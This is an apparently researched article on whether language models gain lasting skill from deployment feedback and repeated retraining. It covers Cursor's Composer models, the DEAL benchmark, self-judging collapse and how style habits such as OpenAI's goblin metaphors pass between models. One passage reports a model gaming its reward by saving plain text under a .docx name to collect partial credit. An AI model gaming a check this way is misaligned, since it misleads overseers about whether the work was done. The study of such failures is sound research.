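Live training accounts for only a small part of what Composer can do, according to published results. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued training the model, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks with the same tools the released model would have. As the report describes them, neither stage used rewards from live users.

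The table gives success rates from the technical report, all measured in Cursor's own setup. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests repairs to public software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
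| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched Composer 1.5 on both public tests before Cursor trained it, so Cursor could have kept most of its earlier progress on those tests just by adopting another company's model. Composer 2's further 25 points on CursorBench came from the extra text and the simulated practice. The few per cent that Composer 1.5 gained from live training are on a different scale and cannot be compared directly with these scores, but nothing published suggests that live training contributed that much.

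Whether skill accumulates also depends on changes of base model. Within one generation, each five-hour update builds on the last. But Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so they did not inherit the changes live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights. That training could affect them only through stored data or what Cursor's staff had learned.

The staff's knowledge did carry over. They matched the mix of simulated tasks to the product's most common uses. When choosing a base model, they also tested candidates on questions drawn from cases where Composer had needed to search the web or read a library's source code. Experience with earlier models helped developers decide what later ones should be able to do, as it did when Meta found failures in Hindi in its live traffic.

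Cursor and SpaceXAI have since jointly developed a successor, Grok 4.5, with much more usage data. Its training data included trillions of tokens from real interactions between programmers and agents. Measuring what this data contributed would require a second model trained without it.

The technical report also argues that reinforcement learning gave Composer 2 new abilities as well as making it more consistent. If training only made a model more reliable at what it could already do, its average score should rise, while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds should stay about the same. Both rose during Composer 2's training. But this is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems, because greater reliability alone can raise both. A solution that the model already finds once in 1,000 attempts will appear in fewer than 1% of batches of eight. If training makes it appear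 once in ten attempts, 57% of such batches will contain it.

### A controlled test with one verdict per task

A product like Cursor changes in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controlled test called DEAL. An agent receives a stream of tasks, does each one once for the user, and gets one score from 0 to 1 and one written comment on each result.

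One stream has 1,800 research tasks based on 252 AI papers and their code, such as checking whether the code implements what a paper describes. The other has 2,000 office tasks based on a company's files, such as analysing customer retention and putting the results in a spreadsheet. Each stream has another 200 tasks held out of training. A language model, Gemma4-31B, plays the user and judges the work against a hidden rubric, a list of requirements written for the task. Rubrics typically have 16 items for research and 10 for office work.

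Training on one attempt has an obvious weakness, because a low score does not provide a better attempt to learn from. Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, therefore has the model practise the task again in private:

1. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts the user's task.
2. After the user has responded, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies, without seeing the feedback.
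3. An unchanged copy of the original model reads the task, the delivered work and the user's feedback, and writes its own rubric.
4. The same unchanged model scores each private attempt against this rubric, normally three times, and the median counts.
5. Training reinforces attempts that scored above the average of the seven and discourages those below it.

The scorer tends to give scores that are too high, but a bias shared by all seven attempts cancels out when training compares each one with the average. Tan and colleagues also showed that if each score is off by at most ε after allowing for the shared bias, the attempt with the highest score is at most 2ε worse in true quality than the best attempt. The chosen attempt scored at least as high as the best one, so it can be worse only by as much as errors raised its own score and lowered the other's, each by at most ε.

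They tested the method mainly on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, and compared it with three others. REINFORCE++ trains the model on the user's score for the delivered attempt. EvoSkill and CASCADE leave the weights unchanged. EvoSkill turns feedback into written instructions, and CASCADE retrieves past successes as examples. The table gives scores out of 100 on the held-out tasks and on three outside benchmarks.

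| Method | Research, held out | AARRI-Bench (research) | Office work, held out | PinchBench (office work) | ClawGym-Bench (office work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.30 | 35.38 | 40.24 | 55.11 | 46.61 |
| EvoSkill | 26.90 | 30.88 | 40.90 | 50.87 | 46.86 |
| CASCADE | 24.93 | 35.25 | 45.59 | 56.18 | 46.26 |
| REINFORCE++ | 36.95 | 37.01 | 44.54 | 57.99 | 47.44 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | 41.22 | 38.60 | 46.81 | 59.54 | 50.27 |

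On the research stream, the model's score on held-out tasks nearly doubled. The score rose fastest early on, reaching 34.55 after 500 tasks and gaining less than 7 points over the other 1,300. Self-Rewarded Exploration also came first on every measure in the table when the researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-9B.

In DEAL, the model also learned to game its reward. Some office tasks required a Word document, and the model could save plain text under a name ending in .docx. The simulated user read the text and gave partial credit, so the model did this more and more as training went on. Tan and colleagues then gave zero to any submission with a missing or malformed file.

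### What the user's verdict added

Further runs on the research stream separate the user's feedback from the extra practice.

| Training on the research stream | Research, held out | AARRI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.30 | 35.38 |
| User's score for the delivered attempt | 36.95 | 37.01 |
| The same, with twice as many updates | 38.40 | 37.43 |
| Seven private attempts, no user feedback | 37.39 | 37.25 |
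| Seven private attempts, with user feedback | 41.22 | 38.60 |
| The same, with the tasks in another order | 40.66 | 37.50 |

Private practice without any user feedback still produced about four fifths of the full gain. In that run, the original model wrote its rubric from the task description and files alone. Deployment was still useful because it supplied realistic tasks with the files needed to attempt them. The user's verdict raised the score by almost 16 points without private practice, but by only about 4 points when added to it.

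On 100 research tasks, the model's seven private attempts at each task averaged 29.9 points, while the best of the seven averaged 60.1. The model could already do much better work occasionally, but it needed a way to identify that work. When the scorer had used the user's feedback, the attempt it picked averaged 50.2 points, compared with 44.1 when it had not. The feedback helped select better work that the model could already produce, which is the kind of learning the reweighting formula describes.

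The final score depended heavily on the number of private attempts per task. It was 33.92 with three attempts and 36.51 with five, both below the 36.95 that the model reached by simply training on the user's score. When Tan and colleagues applied the hindsight method to seven private attempts per task, it reached only 26.10 and brought no gain on AARRI-Bench, in line with its poor results on unseen programming problems.

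Misleading comments did less harm than one might expect. In shorter runs of 320 tasks, a model whose simulated user wrote a misleading comment four times in five reached 28.95, slightly above the 28.23 it reached with no feedback. But the scores that came with the comments were accurate, and the model writing the rubric could check the comments against the task and its files. Still, in one case a misleading comment told it to rank the lowest average first, and it put the reversed order into its rubric. Wrong lessons like this could build up over many rounds of retraining.

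Real users rate few answers and often comment vaguely, so their feedback would be much weaker than that of DEAL's simulated user, which judges almost every task against a full list of requirements. Tan and colleagues call their protocol an idealised simplification. When they withheld feedback on half the tasks in a short run, the model still improved substantially, probably because most of the improvement came from private practice.

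Private practice also requires a task that the agent can repeat from the same starting point. This is easy when the task uses a folder of files, which can be copied, but hard when it involves negotiating with a supplier. The researchers left out tasks that needed network access.

### Notes instead of new weights

An agent might also learn as it works by keeping notes, without changing its weights. The two note-keeping methods gave mixed results in DEAL. CASCADE raised the small model's score on the held-out office tasks from 40.24 to 45.59, close to the result of retraining. EvoSkill helped on held-out research tasks, but during the streams it lowered the agent's scores by 1.07 points on research and 6.50 on office work, compared with no learning.

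Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model using the written instructions. Qwen3.5-9B opened its instructions less than 1% of the time. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, opened its instructions 80% of the time and scored 87.52 on research tasks with them and 81.13 without them. When both models received the same instructions, GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4 on the 83 tasks that both completed, and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 63.0.

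Choosing the right notes was also difficult. In one case, CASCADE retrieved a past success on the same paper, but that task had been to match the paper to its code, and the new one was to check its arithmetic.

In DEAL, retraining therefore showed its clear lead over notes in small models that use notes poorly. The lead could be smaller for a stronger model, but Tan and colleagues did not retrain GLM-5.2 to test this.

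### How far the skill spreads

The research stream raised the score on held-out tasks by 19.9 points but the score on AARRI-Bench by only 3.2. The held-out tasks came from the same collection of papers as the practice tasks and called for the same kinds of work. AARRI-Bench also tests research work, but its tasks come from another source, and a program checks every result. The version used here had 80 tasks, so 3.2 points equals between two and three tasks. When the researchers repeated the training with the tasks in another order, the gain was 2.1 points.

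Skill from the office stream seems to have transferred further. The gain was 6.6 points on held-out tasks, 4.4 on PinchBench and 3.7 on ClawGym-Bench. PinchBench and ClawGym-Bench are less independent than AARRI-Bench, though. Gemma4-31B, which simulated the user during training, judged all of PinchBench and part of ClawGym-Bench, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly. The office stream's designers also used ClawGym, among other sources, to choose which abilities to practise.

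Learning from one kind of work neither damaged the model's other abilities nor clearly improved them. Tan and colleagues averaged its scores on seven tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The average was 52.9 both before training and after the office stream. It was 55.2 after the research stream, but nearly half of that rise came from BBEH, a reasoning test whose scoring method makes it sensitive to very low marks on a few of its parts.

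Composer shows a similar pattern, even though its gains came from simulated practice. In Cursor's setup, Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Kimi's makers reported a SWE-bench Multilingual score of 73.0% in their own setup, almost the same as Composer 2's 73.7% in Cursor's. Much of Composer 2's advantage on that test may therefore be skill in using Cursor's tools.

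Composer 2.5's results also depended on which coding tool each model used. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares scores on an independent index of coding tests. Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, when each model used its own company's tool and the two rivals ran at their highest reasoning settings. When all three used Cursor's tool, Composer 2.5 came first.

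This kind of local skill is still useful. A new employee also learns the firm's files and tools first, and nobody expects that to make them better at chemistry. To improve at many jobs, a successor would need practice at many jobs. A widely used agent can collect that practice, at least where users want the same result.

Cursor is also exploring the opposite course of tailoring Composer to particular organisations or types of work. A version trained within one firm could learn that firm's conventions, but it would have fewer sessions to learn from, and what it learned would be less useful to other firms.

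## Many rounds of retraining: growth, plateau and decay

Most of the experiments described so far retrained a model once or took it through a single stream of tasks. An employee's skill builds up over years, so the comparison with learning on the job depends on whether a model keeps its gains through the next round of retraining and adds to them.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade when each generation trains on text the previous one wrote. In this effect, called model collapse, unusual outputs disappear and the models' range shrinks. But their loop kept every output, regardless of quality. As Yi and colleagues recount, researchers have since slowed or stopped the decline by adding to old data rather than replacing it, mixing in fresh data from people, and filtering outputs before training on them. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026)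 cites experiments in which models trained on a checked subset of synthetic data did much better than those trained on unchecked data, and sometimes better than those trained on a full dataset written by people.

A filter changes the long-run outcome as well as the speed of decline. In the linear-equation analysis by Yi and colleagues, filtering helps at first because it discards answers that are far off, which reduces random error. The gains then level off, and they can reverse if the verifier is wrong. The model eventually settles on the verifier's own answer, and a stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there.

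### Five generations of planners

With a perfect filter, gains can add up for several rounds. Corrêa and colleagues had Qwen3 4B attempt 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacked blocks), Rovers (planning the work of robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes to their goals without trapping them in corners). A program checked every plan. The researchers kept the shortest valid plan for each task, fine-tuned the next generation on the collected plans, and repeated the process. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

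| Domain | Original model | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 196% |

By the third generation, the model had already made 95% of its total gain in Blocksworld, 100% in Rovers and 74% in Sokoban. The researchers continued to ten generations and saw smaller improvements after the fifth, but no sign of collapse.

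Later generations also solved harder problems. In Blocksworld, the original model's valid plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. Better formatting alone can't easily explain this change, but it fits the researchers' account, in which a model learns from its solutions to easy tasks and then solves harder ones, whose solutions train the next generation. Success also became more consistent, as the number of Rovers tasks solved in all three runs rose from 1 to 105.

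The same account may also explain why growth slowed. A task contributes nothing to training until some generation solves it, and by the fifth round the filter had passed plans for only 356 of the 1,000 Blocksworld tasks. The unfiltered version had 4,017 training examples by then, but its score had peaked at 84 in the third generation and fallen since.

The experiment has two important limits. Unlike users, its checker never makes mistakes. The researchers also tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied the training plans, so the scores don't measure how well the skill transfers to new tasks. Memorization can't fully explain the results, since the fifth generation solved only 154 Blocksworld tasks after training on solutions to 356. But most of the tasks it solved may have been ones it had trained on.

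Corrêa and colleagues ran a second experiment with ten domains, adding jobs such as ferrying cars and painting floor tiles, but did not test the model on domains it had never practised. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) did test this, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ten domains from the same planning competition. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of problems in those domains and for none in unfamiliar ones. Rewarding it with a plan checker's verdicts reduced the need for example plans but did not help it plan in unfamiliar domains.

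The evidence is better for transfer to new problems of the same kind. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models play two grid games without being given the rules. After each move, the model received a description of the result, such as the player hitting a wall. The model wrote down general lessons from its games, and training then changed its weights so that it played as if it were reading those notes. The updated model then played again, producing better games to learn from.

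The models solved a larger share of held-out maps over successive rounds, without any score or reward model. Notes alone stopped helping as they filled the model's context, but moving them into the weights raised performance above the level that notes alone had reached. But the game's descriptions were always accurate and came from outside the model, so this loop had a much better source of information than a typical chat.

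Skill can accumulate through the training data even when no weights carry over from one generation to the next. Corrêa and colleagues restarted every generation from the original Qwen3 4B, so later models were better only because the collection of solved tasks had grown. A developer that builds each major model from scratch can accumulate skill in the same way, and can remove bad data before the next start. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes six rounds of training a model that reasons about physical scenes, using data the team had assembled. During these rounds, the team removed contaminated sources and restarted from the pretrained model, so nothing learned from those sources remained in the weights.

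Gains also levelled off over those six rounds. Early fixes to formats and data helped raise the score for locating objects and the places to handle them from the mid-thirties to the mid-sixties. In later rounds, some skills made single-digit gains while others got worse.

### A year of nightly retraining

Deployed models rarely have a perfect checker. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested repeated retraining without one in 127 simulated lives, each following a small Qwen3 model for up to a year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night a judge chose attempts to use as lessons, and training adjusted a small add-on set of weights to reproduce them, along with recent lessons from earlier nights.

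Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Exams on 50 held-out shopping requests scored the model from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched what the user wanted. The table compares a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average scores after 14 days. Each row averages five lives, except the one for self-judgment alone, which averages four because one crashed.

| Judge | How it chooses lessons | Score on day 14 |
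|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Accepts purchases that score at least half marks | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Accepts attempts the user praised, and never misreads a reaction | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model reviews its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | The model also reads the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No learning | None | 14.2 |

The self-judging models improved quickly and then decayed. By day 7 they had reached 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for models trained on the true outcome. A week later, every self-judging model had fallen below its day-7 score.

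Kongsilp then did a year-long run of five self-judging models that also read the user's words. Their scores rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 within two weeks of the start, and were at 5 on the last day. One model trained on true outcomes reached 64 after two weeks and stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. In shorter tests, four designs for the add-on weights, some of them meant to protect old learning, did not prevent the decline.

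The model learned a narrow skill, which was to complete a purchase before running out of steps. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. The judges also weren't compared under quite the same conditions, because every judge except the true outcome triggered a second try after a failure, and training used the successful retries.

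### Polite users and hidden results

A model that judges its own attempts can change its standard as it trains. Kongsilp therefore built a separate reader, a small language model trained beforehand on reactions from other conversations and then frozen. It sees the user's request and what the user does next, but never the model's attempt. It can accept the attempt, reject it or abstain.

The first version of the reader worked with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users behave more like people, who may thank an assistant for trying even when they leave without what they came for. A second version of the reader mistook some of these polite exits for successes. One simulated shopper wanted loafers, got nothing, and left after saying "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the reader gave the attempt the top score.

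Three of the five models that learned through this reader fell to scores of 0 to 3 after a single night and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three polite give-ups. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 reached with true outcomes.

A few mistakes could do this much damage because there was little else to learn from that night. Training also counted each step separately, so an attempt that wandered for the full 15 steps had five times the weight of a purchase made in three. Kongsilp then made each lesson count once and delayed training until there were five new lessons, but two of five models still collapsed. A model that has stopped buying has almost no successes to learn from, which makes recovery difficult.

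A third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if they have. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the failure it was meant to fix, so this was not an independent test. The third version also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

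Four of the five models using the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one give-up on its first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of what each had learned came from failures.

Reading users more accurately doesn't help when the users are misinformed. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, in which the model serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Success depends on changes to a database that customers can't see. The stricter reader correctly identified customers as grateful, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three lives. The models practised only airline and retail tasks.

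| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7B, customer reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6B, customer reactions | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

Changes of less than about 10 points are within the noise. The clearest difference between the judges is in the larger model's airline score, which ended at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customer reactions. Before any training, 20 of the 34 conversations that the reader accepted (59%) were failures. That share rose to 80% during training, as one would expect if a model that fails more often is also thanked for more failures.

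### How wrong lessons build up

In WebShop, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. Across the 97 lives that lasted at least 14 days and in which the model learned anything in that time, the Spearman rank correlation between the two was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Without the models trained on true outcomes, it was −0.61.

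The link between learning from failures and collapsing is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures and may then learn from them. The first night is a fairer test because the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that used one of the separate readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that model had never learned from anything.

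Wrong lessons explain less about the self-judging models. Between 17% and 47% of their lessons were failures, but this share differed little between the models that did well and those that did badly. Another cause may be that self-judgment reinforces the answers a model already tends to give. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler form of self-judgment, in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy at first kept up with training on the correct answers, but then fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it.

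When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was right. Training on 128 or fewer problems was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led to collapse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems can make things worse. Suppose a model answers each question A or B, gives three answers, and receives a reward for those that match the majority. If the probability of A is p, training pushes towards A with an average strength of

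F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when A is ahead and negative when B is, so each question on its own moves towards whichever is ahead. But the questions share the network's weights, and a weight that favours A on every question is pushed by all of them.

If a model has a 60% chance of answering A on one question and a 60% chance of answering B on another, the pushes towards A are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If a random fluctuation then raises the chance of A by five percentage points on both questions, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. The net push is now towards A, so the fluctuation grows. If the model had started with a 90% chance of A on the first question and of B on the second, the same fluctuation would have produced pushes of +0.043 and −0.089. The net push would have been towards B, so the fluctuation would have shrunk. The switch from growing to shrinking happens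 at a starting confidence of about 79%.

With more questions, each gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to become certain, which gives the shared fluctuation more time to grow. Ding derives the approximate number of questions at which every answer ends up the same:

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² ln[F\*/F₀])

Here δ is the size of the initial fluctuation, λ is how strongly the questions share weights, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. All else equal, a model that starts at 75% confidence can train on about 27 times as many questions before collapsing as one that starts at 60%.

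In a small neural network, Ding found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. The theory predicts the behavior of real networks less reliably, because the way questions share weights changes during training. Predictions made at the start of training underestimated the danger of collapse.

Self-judgment can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In a study by He and colleagues, models learned to combine given numbers into a target number and checked their own arithmetic. Accuracy kept improving, and an instruction-tuned model went from above 60% to over 80%. In DEAL, a judge that never changed during training also supported lasting improvement over a stream of 1,800 tasks.

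### Scarce lessons, lopsided lessons and forgetting

The models that used the stricter reader declined even though most of their lessons were correct. They learned from about two attempts a day, while models trained on true outcomes learned from about 20. Kongsilp does not settle the cause, but suggests limiting a true-outcome model to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons is enough to cause the decline. Some models in earlier experiments had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, though those runs lasted only 14 days.

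One possible cause is repetition. Each night's training included the most recent 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, a lesson stayed in that set for about two days, but at two a day it stayed for about three weeks. The models may have fitted a few old shopping trips too closely. If so, a larger supply of varied lessons would help even if the share of wrong ones stayed the same.

Correct lessons can also be unevenly spread across jobs. On τ²-bench, about three quarters of the lessons chosen by true outcome came from airline tasks, although there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. The models succeeded more often on airline tasks, and only successes became lessons. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at one job and 5% at another, and practises both equally, it will get six times as many lessons from the first. A developer could balance the lessons across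 jobs, but Kongsilp did not test this.

Uneven practice may also have contributed to the fall in telecom scores, from 32% to 10% for the larger model trained on true outcomes, since none of the lessons came from telecom. Forgetting old tasks is a long-standing problem in neural networks, because training on a new task changes weights that the old ones depend on. But it is a poor explanation for the decline of the shopping models that judged their own work, since the year-long model trained on true outcomes had the same kind of add-on weights and kept its skill.

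Commercial training usually causes less forgetting than such small experiments might suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after almost 30 real cases of further training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same average score.

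The study also corrected for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scores 60% both before and after training would appear to forget about 5% of the questions through luck alone. After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on culture and general knowledge questions. Larger models tended to forget less. Results varied when developers applied extensive reasoning training to an instruction-tuned model, which is closer to updating a deployed assistant than to training one from scratch.

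The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar target performance, mainly because the model learns from its own current outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) links lower forgetting to staying close to the original model's probabilities. Stored chats often come from older or different models, so a successor that only imitates them loses some of this protection. Dong and colleagues had the current model write new answers during training, which preserved the protection, and they reported less forgetting than with answers from another source.

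### What scale may change

A shortage of training examples should matter less for a company with millions of users. One misread user reaction could make up most of the data in a small model's first night of training, but it would have little influence among thousands of good examples. Some kinds of work would still be rare, and successful examples of the hardest work would be even rarer.

More users would not correct an error that they share. If τ²-bench had a hundred times as many customers, they would thank the agent for about a hundred times as many failures. A model that read emotions better could not fix this, because the customers really are satisfied. Even when a reaction does hint at failure, a larger model may still miss it. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled training data for the stricter reader mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval.

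A developer can sometimes wait for the result to become visible. Kongsilp proposes learning from customers' later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, which politeness does not affect. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, but they can expose a failure that the customer missed at the time. Large developers can also test each candidate model on held-out tasks, reject it if it has got worse, and go back to an earlier version, which none of the nightly experiments did.

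When models judge their own answers, larger scale may both lower and raise the risk of collapse. He and colleagues found that models which lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from training on correct answers, so stronger starting models may be safer. A frontier model's confident answers are probably also right more often than a weaker model's. But pooling many kinds of tasks gives a shared error more opportunities to spread, and Ding expects the risk to grow with the number of tasks unless the model is confident enough at the start.

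Growth past a few rounds also depends on the supply of tasks. The strongest models can already write valid plans with hundreds of steps, so most of the puzzles that trained Qwen3 4B would add little to their skill. Deployment could keep supplying harder tasks, because people tend to bring more difficult work to a more capable assistant. Those tasks would add to a successor's skill only if the current model sometimes succeeds at them and somebody can tell when it has.

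## How habits of style pass from one model to the next

Skill builds up from model to model only if somebody can tell when a model has succeeded, but a habit of style can grow without such a check and without any user asking for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, the use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, through several of the company's models.

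In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

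The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

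OpenAI had used a special reward to train its models to adopt the Nerdy personality. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI therefore traces the habit to a reward its staff designed, not to users' ratings, although users' complaints helped expose the habit.

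OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet creature words became more common again. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

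### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Step | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended reward | The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in most audited datasets | This preference made the words more common |
| Spread to other contexts | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Training on the Nerdy personality caused the rise in other answers |
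| Persistence in a successor | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, and GPT-5.5 used them often | Reused outputs helped pass on the habit |

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it would not predict the spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding Nerdy answers can change other answers too. If mentions grew by the same proportion with and without the prompt, a rise from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with it would, for example, accompany a rise from about 0.1 to 0.3 without it. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether that reward caused both increases, but OpenAI reports no such run.

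GPT-5.5's habit has another possible explanation. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the company may have applied the same reward again. GPT-5.5 could then have learned the habit from that reward, whether or not older models' text also contributed.

A model trained on a fair sample of its own answers should keep the same word frequencies, so reusing outputs does not necessarily make a habit grow. The frequencies change if a developer uses answers written under one prompt as examples for another. Suppose one in 100 Nerdy answers mentions a goblin, compared with one in 7,800 other answers. If a tenth of the reused answers are Nerdy ones with their prompt removed, about one answer in 900 in the training set will mention a goblin, nearly nine times the rate in other answers. OpenAI does not say whether the answers it reused kept their original prompts.

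### Why style may travel more easily than skill

A turn of phrase, such as a mention of goblins, can appear in an answer about tax, poetry or code, so almost any batch of reused text can contain it, whereas a method for solving equations appears only in answers that need it. Filtering for correct answers does not remove the phrase. If 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong answers mention goblins, so will 2% of the answers that pass the filter. Because such a mention rarely makes an answer wrong, a developer who watches only benchmark scores will not notice it.

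Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately trained a similar habit into Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset, they made the preferred answer mention goblins and the rejected one stay neutral. The trained model discussed goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. The habit was much more common in those answers than in the training data, though the model had learned it from the preference pairs as well as the fine-tuning examples.

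The same researchers found that style can change with little effect on accuracy. Preference training on Dolci, an open dataset used for OLMo 3, had made the model use more bold text, tables, emojis and dashes. The best methods for preventing this returned formatting to its earlier level with almost no loss of benchmark accuracy. But a strong enough change in style does lower accuracy. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to be increasingly playful, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

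Traits may also be easy to pass on because a new model already has them in some form. *Persona vectors* are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and later training changed how strongly the model expressed them without erasing them. Fine-tuning can then strengthen a trait the model already has.

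Later training does not reliably remove such habits. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute failures like this one to accidental patterns in the training data, such as a link between a style of question and answers that contradict the user. In the open model Tülu 3, they traced several failures to the supervised fine-tuning examples, and the patterns had survived the reinforcement learning that followed.

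Automated judges can strengthen a style too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that developers use as stand-ins for human preferences. These models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time, and across all the biases tested, their choices differed from those of most people in 39.4% of comparisons. A developer who uses such a judge to select outputs for training the next model could make each generation's answers more heavily formatted, even without any user feedback.

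Reused outputs also pass on skill. When Corrêa and colleagues kept only valid plans, each of the first few generations of their model solved more planning tasks than the last. The filter would not have removed verbal habits from those plans, so a successor can inherit both. The skill depended on a program that could tell good plans from bad ones, but a habit would have passed on without it. None of these experiments measured a habit and a skill in the same training run, so they do not show how much more easily style passes on than skill.

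### Predicting a shift from the training data

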